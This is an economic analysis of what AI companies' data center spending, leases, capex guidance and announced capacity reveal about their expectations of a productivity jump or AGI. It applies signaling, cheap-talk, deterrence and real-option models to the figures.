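| Assets last six years instead of four | 2.3 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 2.1 |
| xAI and smaller data center companies included | 2.9 |
| Companies catch up near 2027 instead of in 2024 | 3.4 to 5.0 |

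A longer asset life lowers the estimate because it implies that the companies already owned more capital, so the same spending expands it by a smaller proportion. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 when they lower depreciation to 15%, but they prefer to keep 2.7, arguing that a real change in productivity shouldn't depend on a convention about depreciation. That is a reasonable claim about productivity, but the formula for the estimate includes the depreciation rate.

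The timing of the spending matters most. In the model, companies spend $1.2 trillion in 2024, but they actually spent $226 billion. Adding up actual and forecast spending year by year, with 25% annual depreciation, gives about $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting stock. So the multiple of 2.7 is probably too low if the spending forecasts and the four-year life are right.

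The paper also repeats the calculation for each company. The implied jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These estimates depend heavily on how much each company spent in 2022, so they don't show that Oracle's managers are three times as optimistic as Amazon's. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022 and $9 billion in 2023, and starting from the 2023 figure would cut its estimate to about 3.6. Amazon's starting figure is inflated because much of its 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI. If half of that spending went on things like warehouses, and that half stayed level afterwards, the estimate for the rest of Amazon would be about 3.0.

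The 15% required return cancels out of the estimate if it stayed the same, because it then affects desired capital equally before and after the jump. If it had fallen to 10%, the user cost would be 35 cents instead of 40, the companies would want 22% more capital with no change in productivity, and the implied jump would shrink to about 2.2. But a lower required return can't explain the whole expansion. The user cost would have to fall to about 21 cents, which is less than depreciation alone, so investors would have to accept a loss. Wachter and Wachter think that required returns, if anything, rose.

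### A past jump or an expected one

In the paper, the 2.7-fold jump happened before 2024 and the companies are catching up with it. The same capital stock could also follow from a jump that has not happened yet. Companies in the model choose their capital a year before they learn how productive it will be, so they build partly for the chance of a jump. If p is the chance of a J-fold jump in the coming year, the marginal product they expect is the no-jump figure multiplied by

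$$\Omega = (1-p) + p\,J^{2/3}$$

The companies then build until the expected marginal product is back at 40 cents, which takes a capital stock larger by a factor of Ω to the power 3/2. For desired capital to rise 2.69-fold with no jump so far, Ω must equal 2.69 to the power 2/3, or about 1.93. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{0.93}{J^{2/3} - 1}$$

For a tenfold jump, J^(2/3) is about 4.64, so p is 0.93/3.64, or about 26%. For a hundredfold jump, J^(2/3) is about 21.5, so p is 0.93/20.5, or about 4.5%. Managers with any of the beliefs in the table would want the same amount of capital.

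| What managers believe | Last dollar earns, if no new jump | Last dollar earns, if a new jump comes |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity has already risen 2.69-fold | 40 cents | (none expected) |
| 26% chance of a tenfold jump next year | 21 cents | 96 cents |
| 4.5% chance of a hundredfold jump next year | 21 cents | about $4.46 |

In each of the last two rows the average, weighted by the probabilities, comes to 40 cents.

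These beliefs imply very different timelines. If the yearly odds stayed the same, managers who gave a tenfold jump 26% would think it more likely than not within three years. Managers who gave a hundredfold jump 4.5% would put the chance within three years at about 13%, and would need about fifteen years to reach even odds. Those who believed in the past jump might expect no further one at all. (The odds in the last two rows can't continue forever in the model, because expected growth would exceed the discount rate and the AI sector would be worth an infinite amount. They can hold for a limited number of years.)

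In the model, managers who were certain that productivity would jump a hundredfold in 2040, with no increase before then, would have no reason to build extra capacity in 2026, because they could build it in 2039. In the simple version, where construction takes no more than a year, only the chance of a jump in the next year affects investment. Longer construction times would make later years matter too, but servers built in 2026 would wear out in four years, long before 2040. So if the companies are investing rationally and nothing else has changed, they must believe either that productivity has already risen a great deal or that there is some chance of a large rise soon. A chance as low as 4.5% a year would be enough, so they need not expect AGI soon.

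In their slides, Wachter and Wachter list the "conflation" of a jump's size with its probability as a caveat. They write in the paper that building for future jumps would make the past one "somewhat" smaller, but the difference could be considerable. If managers had already expected, from 2024 to 2027, a 50% chance each year of a second jump as large as the first, the first would need to be only about 1.9-fold.

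Evidence from outside the investment data might help to choose between a past jump and an expected one. In the model, a 2.69-fold jump raises the AI sector's output by 93%, or nearly 3% of GDP, before the companies build anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If we take the model's date for the jump literally, this is evidence against a large jump before 2024, but only moderate evidence, because the paper also finds that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast.

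Jessica Wachter was less definite about the date when she spoke to The Capitol Forum. She said the 2.7-fold rise "should happen by 2030", but elsewhere in the conversation she said the productivity growth might come by 2028 or by 2034. The spending formula contains no date for the gain, so it can't be used to determine which date is right.

### The scenarios to 2030

The paper's dates after 2027 are assumptions. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in each of 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in the following year. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. These two 50% chances produce three scenarios.

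| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed chance | AI share of output | Addition to GDP | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The paper's scenarios use these years partly because public forecasts cover them. One forecast it cites comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users in March 2026 put the median date for AGI at about 2028. Citing the scenarios as independent evidence for short timelines would therefore count those forecasts twice. The paper also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The 2.69 would be the same if the paper's coin flips were in the 2040s instead.

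After 2029, the yearly chance of a jump drops to about 4%, a figure derived from share prices. Companies in the S&P 500 index pay yearly dividends worth about 1.06% of their share price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 2.69-fold jump adds 169%, so a yearly chance of 0.07/1.69, or about 4%, gives that growth on average. This estimate depends heavily on the required return, and would fall to about 3% if investors required only 6%. It also reflects the expectations of investors in all kinds of companies, most of which are not involved in building data centers.

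The moderate scenario follows from the spending alone, without the coin flips. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that its yearly effect on the economy would be about as large as that of the information technology boom of the 1990s. In this scenario, capex falls to about 40% of the 2027 forecast, because the companies have finished catching up and only need to replace what wears out.

Even the scenario that the paper calls a singularity falls short of what Dario Amodei expects. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. To reach that, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its 2027 size, which would take roughly three more jumps. The productivity that justifies present spending is therefore far below what Amodei forecasts.

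### What managers believe and what is true

Wachter and Wachter state that their method estimates the productivity jump that managers expect, which may differ from the real one. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s. Each company may also build as though it will win most of the market, so that together they build more than the market can use. Other factors could make the estimate lower than the jump managers expect, because cautious managers and companies that restrict supply to keep prices high invest less than their forecasts justify.

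The slides give 2.7 as both a lower bound and an upper bound, but on different things. It is a lower bound on what managers believe, because the calculation assumes the companies only break even, and an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic. The lower-bound claim seems too strong, because a six-year asset life, cheaper capital or hope of a future jump could each justify the same spending even if managers believed the past jump was smaller than 2.7.

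Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, makes a similar criticism. It accepts the spending as a good measure of what AI companies believe, but says that what they must believe for the spending to be rational "is not necessarily the truth". It recommends using the moderate scenario for decisions and treats the other two as tail cases. This conflicts with the paper's 75% chance of at least one further jump, but that figure comes from an assumed coin flip, and the brief is right not to rely on it.

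A listener on The Capitol Forum's call suggested that the paper assumes the investments are rational. "That is absolutely true," Jessica Wachter replied, adding that the argument would have a problem if companies were investing without thinking about the future. She defended the assumption by noting that the largest American companies have mostly allocated their capital well over the past twenty years. The host, Teddy Downey, disagreed and cited Meta's spending on the metaverse. Another listener asked about government bailouts. The model leaves them out, but a company that expected one could justify the same spending with a smaller jump.

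## When investment is a costly signal and when it is cheap talk

Wachter and Wachter assume that a company builds only for the income the building will bring. But a company may spend partly to influence the investors, recruits, officials and competitors who watch what it builds. Economists distinguish a costly signal, an action that shows a belief because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked it, from cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and binds no one. AI companies' published plans contain both, and headline totals often add them together.

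### Spending that only a believer would choose

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) set out the standard model of costly signals, in which employers can't see how productive applicants are. In his example, some applicants produce 2 units of value and others produce 1. Education doesn't make them more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 she would get without studying, so she studies. A less productive applicant would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he doesn't, and employers can tell the two apart.

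Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Income from ordinary customers is worth $4 billion today, and AGI would add $10 billion if it arrived during the data center's life. One company, the believer, gives AGI a 50% chance, so it values the data center at $9 billion and would lose $1 billion by building. Another company, the doubter, gives AGI a 5% chance, so it values the data center at $4.5 billion and would lose $5.5 billion. Suppose also that investors offer cheaper capital, worth $3 billion, to any company they think is a believer. The believer would then gain $2 billion by building, while the doubter would still lose $2.5 billion even if building convinced investors that it was a believer.

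If ordinary customers would pay more, both companies build. With $8.5 billion of ordinary income, the believer makes a profit even without a reward from investors, and the doubter would lose only $1 billion without one. Investors then can't tell the two apart. If half of the builders are believers, investors will offer half the reward, $1.5 billion, which still more than covers the doubter's loss.

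| | Ordinary income worth $4 billion | Ordinary income worth $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Believer's result before the reward | Loses $1 billion | Gains $3.5 billion |
| Doubter's result before the reward | Loses $5.5 billion | Loses $1 billion |
| Investors' reward for building | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Who builds | Believer only | Both |

With these figures, the data center separates the two companies cleanly only if ordinary income is worth between $2 billion and $6.5 billion. Below $2 billion neither company builds, and above $6.5 billion the doubter starts to gain by imitating the other. Spence made the same point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost, because everyone then invests heavily. Anthropic and Amazon both report more demand than they can serve, so much of the capacity under construction in 2026 is probably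 too useful to separate believers from doubters.

For investment to signal a company's belief about AI timelines, its cost must also depend on that belief. If building is cheap mainly for companies with a lot of cash, investors can infer from the spending which companies have cash.

### When a statement is enough

Statements that cost nothing can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed speaker and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range containing the truth, and that talk can be more informative when their goals are more alike.

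Suppose investors think a chief executive might expect AGI at any time from now to 20 years away, with every date equally likely. She wants them to plan for a date two years earlier than she expects. If they took exact dates at face value, she would subtract two years, so exact dates can't be credible. But she can credibly say "soon" or "later". Investors take "soon" to mean within 14 years and plan for the midpoint, 7 years. They take "later" to mean 14 to 20 years and plan for 17. An executive who expects AGI in 13 years wants investors to plan for 11, which is closer to 7 than to 17, so she says "soon". One who expects it in 15 years wants them to plan for 13, so she says "later".

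Investors who hear "soon" can therefore rule out only the longest waits, even though this executive's bias is small. If she wanted to shift their plans by five years or more, she would say "soon" whatever she expected, and they would learn nothing from it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the speaker and listener want the same thing, but reveals nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. By this logic, a company's internal planning memo is more informative than its public forecasts, and what it tells a competitor reveals very little.

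*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and lying without penalty as two ends of a continuum. Many corporate statements fall between them. Earnings guidance, a company's official forecast of its own results and spending, is one example, because investors can check it within months and executives who knowingly mislead them risk lawsuits.

### What it costs to back out

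The table ranks investment acts from least to most binding. The order is approximate because terms vary. For example, a large cancellation fee can bind a company more than a lenient take-or-pay contract (where the buyer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it).

| Act | What withdrawal costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Some embarrassment | The company, and any town or supplier that planned around it |
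| Letter of intent | Time and legal fees, usually no penalty | Both sides, especially one that held land or equipment |
| Earnings guidance | Credibility, perhaps a lower share price | Shareholders and executives |
| Cancellable order | A fee, or payment during a notice period | The buyer up to that amount, then the supplier |
| Take-or-pay contract | The remaining price, less anything earned by reselling the capacity | The buyer, or the supplier if the buyer goes bankrupt |
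| Cash spent on assets with no other use | Everything spent | Shareholders, and lenders if the company can't repay them |

Anthropic's contracts include both cancelable orders and much firmer commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes an agreement worth up to $84.5 billion for capacity associated with SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's $111.1 billion of commitments to Google run through 2033 and are non-cancelable. A headline total that adds the two together gives spending Anthropic can cancel in three months the same weight as spending it is bound to for seven years. MarketWatch's $807 billion total for Anthropic has this problem because, according to IBTimes UK, it combines commitments with potential spending.

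Capex guidance was informative in 2026, even though it is not binding. In January the four largest spenders forecast at least $640 billion of capex for the year, by Fitzgerald's count. By October their forecast was $720 to $740 billion, and they had already spent more than $515 billion. To meet it, they would need to spend $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. So the January forecasts were, if anything, too low.

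Even a company's most binding spending commitments may reveal nothing about its expectations for AGI, because it can use the same chips to serve ordinary customers. A company that signs a ten-year take-or-pay contract shows only that it expects demand for computing.

### How much announced capacity becomes real

Analysts measure data centers in gigawatts (GW) of electric power, and their counts show that developers announce more capacity than they build. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) compares the capacity developers have announced in the United States with the capacity Rystad expects them to add, based on each project's operator, customer and power supply. The figures for 2027–28 are calculated by subtraction.

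| Planned for | Announced | Expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |
| Total | 300 GW | 121 GW | 40% |

Rystad expects only about a quarter of the capacity announced for the end of the decade to arrive by 2030, and these are the announcements people cite as signs of the industry's long-run expectations. Its forecasts give speculative projects little or no weight, and some of the missing capacity may arrive after 2030. Other counts are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that American developers had 241 GW in the pipeline at the end of 2025, with about a third of the projects under active development. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI sites worldwide by satellite. They had reached 17 GW by September 2026 and should total about 50 GW when complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI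 data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

Analysts disagree more about how much near-term capacity will be delayed. Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would miss the year, because only about 5 of 16 GW was under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, replied that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They argue that Sightline mostly tracks publicly announced megaprojects, which are the most likely to be delayed, such as a 5 GW "Data City" whose developer's website had little besides a "Contact Us" button. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has an interest in the dispute because it sells a competing forecast, but its method of checking satellite images and permits for each site seems better suited to the question.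 Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that in October SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of American capacity in 2027, with 22 GW already under construction and most of the rest financed.

In Texas, speculative requests for grid connections began to slow after the state made them more expensive. By April 2026 its grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests for large connections, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be phantom data center demand. A state law introduced a study fee of at least $100,000 and required applicants to document control of a site and accept cuts to their power during shortages. The fee is trivial for a developer about to spend billions but significant for someone filing speculative requests for a dozen sites, which is the difference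 in costs that Spence's model requires. Virginia will go much further in January, requiring 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. Such rules separate developers who intend to build from those who don't, but they don't show why developers want to build.

### OpenAI's changing totals

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was looking at about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. That would average $175 billion a year, about five times OpenAI's total spending of $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In February 2026 the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

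These totals probably differ because they count different things, not because OpenAI lost most of its confidence about AGI over one winter and recovered some of it by summer. Altman's total covered eight years of commitments, while the $600 billion was a target for investors. The July increase came with a lower cash burn forecast of $278 billion, which suggests that OpenAI expected more revenue or more outside funding. It could expect either without expecting AGI sooner. Lowering a stated total by $800 billion also costs OpenAI nothing in itself if no contract commits it to spending the difference.

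### Who is listening

An announcement can even have a negative cost. If a company worth $1 trillion announces a new campus and its shares rise by 1%, its shareholders are $10 billion richer before construction begins. Executives who doubt AI's prospects would gain as much from the announcement as those who believe in them, so it would not be evidence of what they believe. An executive gives better evidence of conviction by announcing a larger budget while expecting investors to dislike it, as Alphabet's investors seemed to in October 2026.

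Labs also have reason to exaggerate how much computing power they will have, because researchers may prefer to join the lab with the most. A small developer may announce a campus to find customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a 400-megawatt project in Texas whose developer promised a first phase within a year while still looking for partners and tenants.

Developers can offer officials jobs and tax revenue in return for permits, but officials can also change the timing of construction by threatening to withhold them. Texas's incoming governor has pledged to pause data center permits from January 2027. Rystad Energy notes that some developers therefore have reason to file early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before the pause. An outsider might mistake this early clearing for a sign of growing confidence in AI.

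### Capacity built to keep rivals out

Competitors are an unusual audience because a company may want them to see its spending and give up. Avinash Dixit (1979 working paper, published 1980) studied how an established company can discourage a newcomer by building capacity first. Once the company has paid for capacity, it has only running costs left to cover, so it will produce more if a newcomer arrives than it would if it still had to buy the capacity. The newcomer can foresee the resulting lower prices and may stay out.

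Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output, and each unit of capacity costs 30 to buy and 10 to run. A newcomer must also pay 144 to enter.

| Established company's capacity | Newcomer's profit if it enters | What the newcomer does | Established company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81 | Enters | 450 |
| 36 | 0 | Has no reason to enter | 864 |

If no newcomer could enter, the established company would build 30 units of capacity and earn 900. The threat of entry makes it worth building 36, even though its demand forecast is the same. An outsider who attributed the extra 20% to a more optimistic forecast would be wrong. The extra capacity shows the newcomer that the company is committed to producing a lot, and it would deter entry even if both companies agreed about when AGI will arrive.

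The threat is credible only if the company would use the capacity. The lecture slides *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* describe a version in which the company runs everything it builds whether or not the newcomer enters. In the two-period market that Robles (2000) considers in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, holding some capacity idle can also make strategic sense. Deterrence is probably a minor motive for AI spending in 2026, because a newcomer can sell nearly any capacity it builds while customers are waiting for more. Deterrence would matter more if supply caught up with demand.

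### Choices that leak a belief

A company can reveal a belief without trying to. Spence observed that students may pay for an education without thinking of it as a signal, and a company may likewise choose its equipment or divide its computing power among its staff without meaning to signal anything. Such a choice reveals the company's belief because it makes sense only to someone who holds that belief.

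Leaks about secret spending are easier to interpret because outsiders don't have to subtract any reward the company gets from an audience. In the earlier example, with $4 billion of ordinary income, a company that built in secret would have to put the chance of AGI at 60% or more to expect to break even. If building publicly also saved it $3 billion in financing costs, 30% would be enough. An outsider who ignored that saving would conclude that the company needed to be at least 60% confident, twice the actual threshold.

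Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so some of the research probably reduced immediate sales. It also made these choices before its prospectus disclosed them, so they were probably not meant to impress investors. This suggests that its managers expected better models to be worth more than the sales they gave up, but it doesn't show whether they expected AGI in three years or twenty. Future spending will be weaker evidence, because Anthropic now knows that investors can see the figure.

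## Option value in staged construction

A company that is unsure when AGI will arrive can buy a site and a grid connection for a data center now and decide about the chips in two years, when it knows more. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make, enlarge, delay or abandon an investment later. A company can buy such an option cheaply without expecting to use it, so outsiders need to know which part of the data center it has paid for to infer its beliefs.

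### The value of waiting

The standard account of option value in investment is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. If a company can postpone an investment but can't undo it, a positive net present value isn't enough to justify investing now. Investing now also has to be worth more than waiting, because a company that builds today gives up the chance to see next year's news before deciding.

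Suppose a data center costs $100 million and next year will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal odds. The average is $120 million, or about $109 million today at a 10% discount rate, so building now has a net present value of about $9 million. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the data center is worth $180 million. It gains $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise. The average gain is $40 million, worth about $36 million today, which is four times the value of building now.

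Waiting is this valuable only if the opportunity is still there next year. If rivals would take so many customers that a late data center earned half as much, it would be worth at most $90 million, so the company would never build it and waiting would be worth nothing.

The company could also pay $15 million now for land and power, keep its place in the market, and pay another $90 million next year to finish. This costs $5 million more than building at once, but the company can stop after the first payment. Half the time it finishes and gains $90 million, for an average gain of $45 million, worth about $41 million today. Subtracting the first payment leaves about $26 million.

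| Choice (values in $ millions) | Late entrant earns the full payoff | Late entrant earns half | Full payoff, but outcomes are 220 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year | 36 | 0 | 55 |
| Buy land and power, then decide | 26 | 26 | 44 |

In the last column the outcomes are more extreme but the average is the same. Building now is worth no more than before, while the other two choices gain about $18 million each because they let the company avoid the bad outcome. So a company might start buying more sites because it has become less certain about AI, even if its average forecast hasn't changed.

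For a company that can wait as long as it likes, a standard formula gives the value V that a project must reach before the company should pay its cost I:

$$V > \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+\mu\beta-r=0$$

Here μ is the average yearly growth in the project's value, σ is how much that value fluctuates from year to year, r is the discount rate, and β is the solution greater than 1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) illustrates a version of the formula with growth of 2.5% and a discount rate of 10%. With those figures, the project must be worth about 1.9 times its cost if σ is 20%, and about 2.4 times if σ is 30%.

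A company that builds when it could have waited is therefore more optimistic than a break-even calculation implies. Wachter and Wachter leave the value of waiting out of their simple model, in which a company can in effect sell unwanted equipment for what it cost, less depreciation. Their factor Ω, which they call the "boom option value", doesn't include it either. If companies can't resell equipment on such good terms, and rivals aren't forcing them to hurry, their managers probably expect more than the 2.7-fold jump. Staging has the opposite effect, since it lets a company start building on a weaker forecast.

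### From land to chips

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studies projects that have a maximum construction speed, earn nothing until finished, and let the company adjust its spending as news arrives. It concludes that ordinary discounting, which treats the spending schedule as fixed, is inadequate for such projects. A data center fits this description well, since the company secures land and a grid connection, then puts up the building (the shell), installs power and cooling equipment, and finally adds the chips.

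Microsoft's accounts roughly show what these stages cost. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the recorded cost of its property and equipment rose by $96.3 billion. Servers, network equipment and software made up 60% of the increase, buildings and improvements 36%, and land only 0.5%. These figures cover the whole company, including offices. The timing and recovery columns in the table are approximate.

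| Stage | Share of Microsoft's increase | When the company commits | What it can recover if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.5% | First, often years before opening | Much of the price, if other developers want the site |
| Grid connection | Not reported separately | Early, because a large connection can take years | Depends on whether another user can take it over |
| Shell | 36%, probably including most cooling | A year or two before opening | Rent from another tenant, perhaps after a refit |
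| Cooling | Not reported separately | During construction | Little, once installed for a particular type of server |
| Chips and other servers | 60% | Last | Rent or a resale price, which depends on demand for AI |

Processors are the largest cost and come last, so a company can delay committing much of its spending. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), an analyst asked how the company would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, answered that most of its capex goes to processors with relatively short lead times, so it could slow its purchases. She called the investment in land and buildings "actually quite flexible", since Microsoft can delay construction or install the processors in stages. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railroad boom collapsed. Both had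 reason to reassure investors, but their answers show that Microsoft has at least considered what it would do if demand fell.

Grid connections may become less flexible, since rules like Virginia's will make it much more expensive to reserve power and then walk away.

The amount a company could recover on its chips is hard to estimate. Hood said prices in the spot market, where buyers get computing assets at short notice, reflected a shortage. Microsoft could therefore probably have sold or rented out spare chips in July 2026. But a cautious company needs to know what its chips would fetch if AI disappointed, when many other companies would be selling too. Suppose a batch that cost $60 million would resell for $45 million during a boom and $15 million during a glut. The company would want to sell mainly during a glut, so it should count on $15 million. Amodei made a similar point to Patel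 about reselling unneeded capacity. High prices for used chips today are therefore poor evidence that buying chips is low-risk.

### Leases that have not begun

Companies can also secure the early stages by signing a lease on a data center that someone else will build. For accounting purposes, the lease begins when the tenant gets the right to use the building. Until then, it appears in a footnote rather than among the tenant's debts. Microsoft's total for leases that had not yet begun more than doubled in nine months, to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and BTW Media reports that it reached $329.1 billion by the end of June. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total for the five largest spenders at about $1.3 trillion.

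The increase doesn't show how much Microsoft signed in a given period. As BTW Media points out, a lease leaves the total when it begins, and the company can add, revise or lose others. Some arrangements still depend on contract conditions, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how many.

A signed lease is mostly an obligation, but a tenant that leases only a building and its power supply can still decide later how many chips to install. Microsoft's payments are also spread out, since its leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for one to 20 years. If it paid the $329.1 billion evenly over 15 years, the annual payment would be about $22 billion, compared with capex of about $170 billion in 2026.

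Lease accounting can also lower reported capex when building plans haven't changed. In July 2026 Microsoft decided to spread the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, this moved many future leases from a category that counts as capex to one that doesn't. Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 fell about 8%, from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Hood said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

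### What each stage reveals

Suppose the data center in the example will be worth $180 million if AGI turns out to be close and $60 million otherwise, and the managers will learn which next year. Let q be the probability they give to AGI being close. Paying $15 million for land and power is worthwhile if

$$q \times \frac{180-90}{1.1} > 15$$

which requires q to be above about 18%. If the company could resell the site for $10 million after bad news, 8% would be enough.

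The calculation changes if the final payment comes due before the managers know whether AGI is close. They have already spent the $15 million, so they compare only the remaining $90 million with the data center's expected value of 60 + 120q, and they finish if q is above 25%. An outsider who compared that value with the full $105 million would put the minimum at about 38%.

| What the company does | Managers must put the chance that AGI is close above |
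|---|---|
| Pays $15 million for land and power it could resell for $10 million | 8% |
| Pays $15 million for land and power it couldn't resell | 18% |
| Pays the last $90 million while AGI is still uncertain | 25% |
| Pays $100 million for everything now, with no chance to wait | 42% |

In this example, buying a site shows that managers think AGI is a real possibility, and filling it with chips shows that they think it is somewhat more likely. As with the server cluster, the inference holds only if ordinary customers would pay too little to cover the remaining cost.

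Present demand explains chip purchases particularly well. Hood said Microsoft quickly sold the extra capacity it brought online during the quarter. Present demand explains a lease that begins in 2033 less well, but such a lease, like a long take-or-pay contract, shows only that managers expect demand for computing.

### When long construction brings spending forward

In the opening example, a company that waits can act on good news immediately. Real data centers take a year or two to build, and Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that such a delay can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty.

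Suppose news about demand will arrive in a year and construction also takes a year. Starting now costs a company $15 million, and it pays the rest only if it decides to open. If it starts now, it can open as soon as good news arrives, rather than waiting for the news and opening a year later. Waiting would lose it a year's profit, which it would not lose if construction were instant.

Ignoring interest, starting early wastes $15 million if the news is bad, an average loss of $7.5 million at even odds. If good news would bring a first-year profit of $10 million, starting early gains an average of $5 million, which is less than the average loss, so the company should wait. Suppose instead that good news would bring a profit of $20 million and bad news would be correspondingly worse. The company would abandon the site after bad news in either case, so the worse outcome doesn't increase its loss.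 The average gain from starting early rises to $10 million, which is more than the average loss, so the company should start now.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) found a similar effect for an electric utility that can't cancel a plant once it has started, but loses money whenever it can't meet demand. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the utility postpone construction and then build a larger plant. When it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible figures it made the utility build slightly earlier and smaller. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that when construction takes long enough, investment first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. Long construction times therefore do not guarantee that uncertainty will speed up investment.

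Uncertainty about how long construction will take can also favor an early start, according to research cited by Jeon and Nishihara (2026). Discounting helps explain why. At a 10% annual discount rate, $100 due in exactly two years is worth $82.60 today, while $100 equally likely to arrive in one year or three is worth about $83. The difference is small, and a company that has promised customers a date may care much more about delays.

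*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996), a study of American manufacturers, supports the older view, finding that greater uncertainty reduced investment. Much of what manufacturers buy probably arrives sooner than a large grid connection, so the result may apply better to chips than to data center sites.

Microsoft's experience shows that a company with too little under construction risks being unable to meet demand. In mid-2025 Hood expected its capacity shortage to ease during the following fiscal year. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that by October she was telling investors, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Demand still exceeded supply in July 2026.

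If these models apply to AI, uncertainty about AGI should delay chip purchases but may speed up commitments to land and power. A company may therefore rush to secure sites because it fears being unprepared for AGI, even if it isn't confident that AGI is near.

### Customers who experiment first

Tewari applies option theory to companies that use AI. In the model, a company can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money at once, but the system may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns how to use AI and can still decide against full deployment.

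In one of Tewari's numerical examples, a deployed system captures only 20% of later improvements. Full deployment is worth −0.098 in the model's units, waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot is worth 0.117. If the company expects faster progress, full deployment becomes profitable at 0.016, but the pilot's value rises to 0.726, so the company has even more reason to postpone full deployment. If the system could instead capture 90% of later improvements, full deployment would be worth 0.947 and the company should deploy fully.

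These figures are illustrative. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, does not model data center builders or strategic competition between adopters. The model still matters for builders because their revenue depends on when customers adopt AI. Customers may buy little computing at first because they expect AI to improve quickly, so slow sales would not show that they doubt its progress. A builder that understood this could expect rapid progress and still delay its chip orders.

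A similar argument may apply to the data center itself. A company can put next year's chips into a building it already has, if the power and cooling are suitable, but the chips it bought this year don't improve. A company that expects much better chips soon therefore has a reason to secure buildings and power now and buy the chips as late as possible.

### Reading a pause

In the opening example, a company that builds now and a company that waits can have the same forecasts and differ only in whether they expect rivals to take their customers. So if a hyperscaler announces the spending cut that many fund managers expected in November 2026, the cut alone won't show that its managers have lost confidence in AI.

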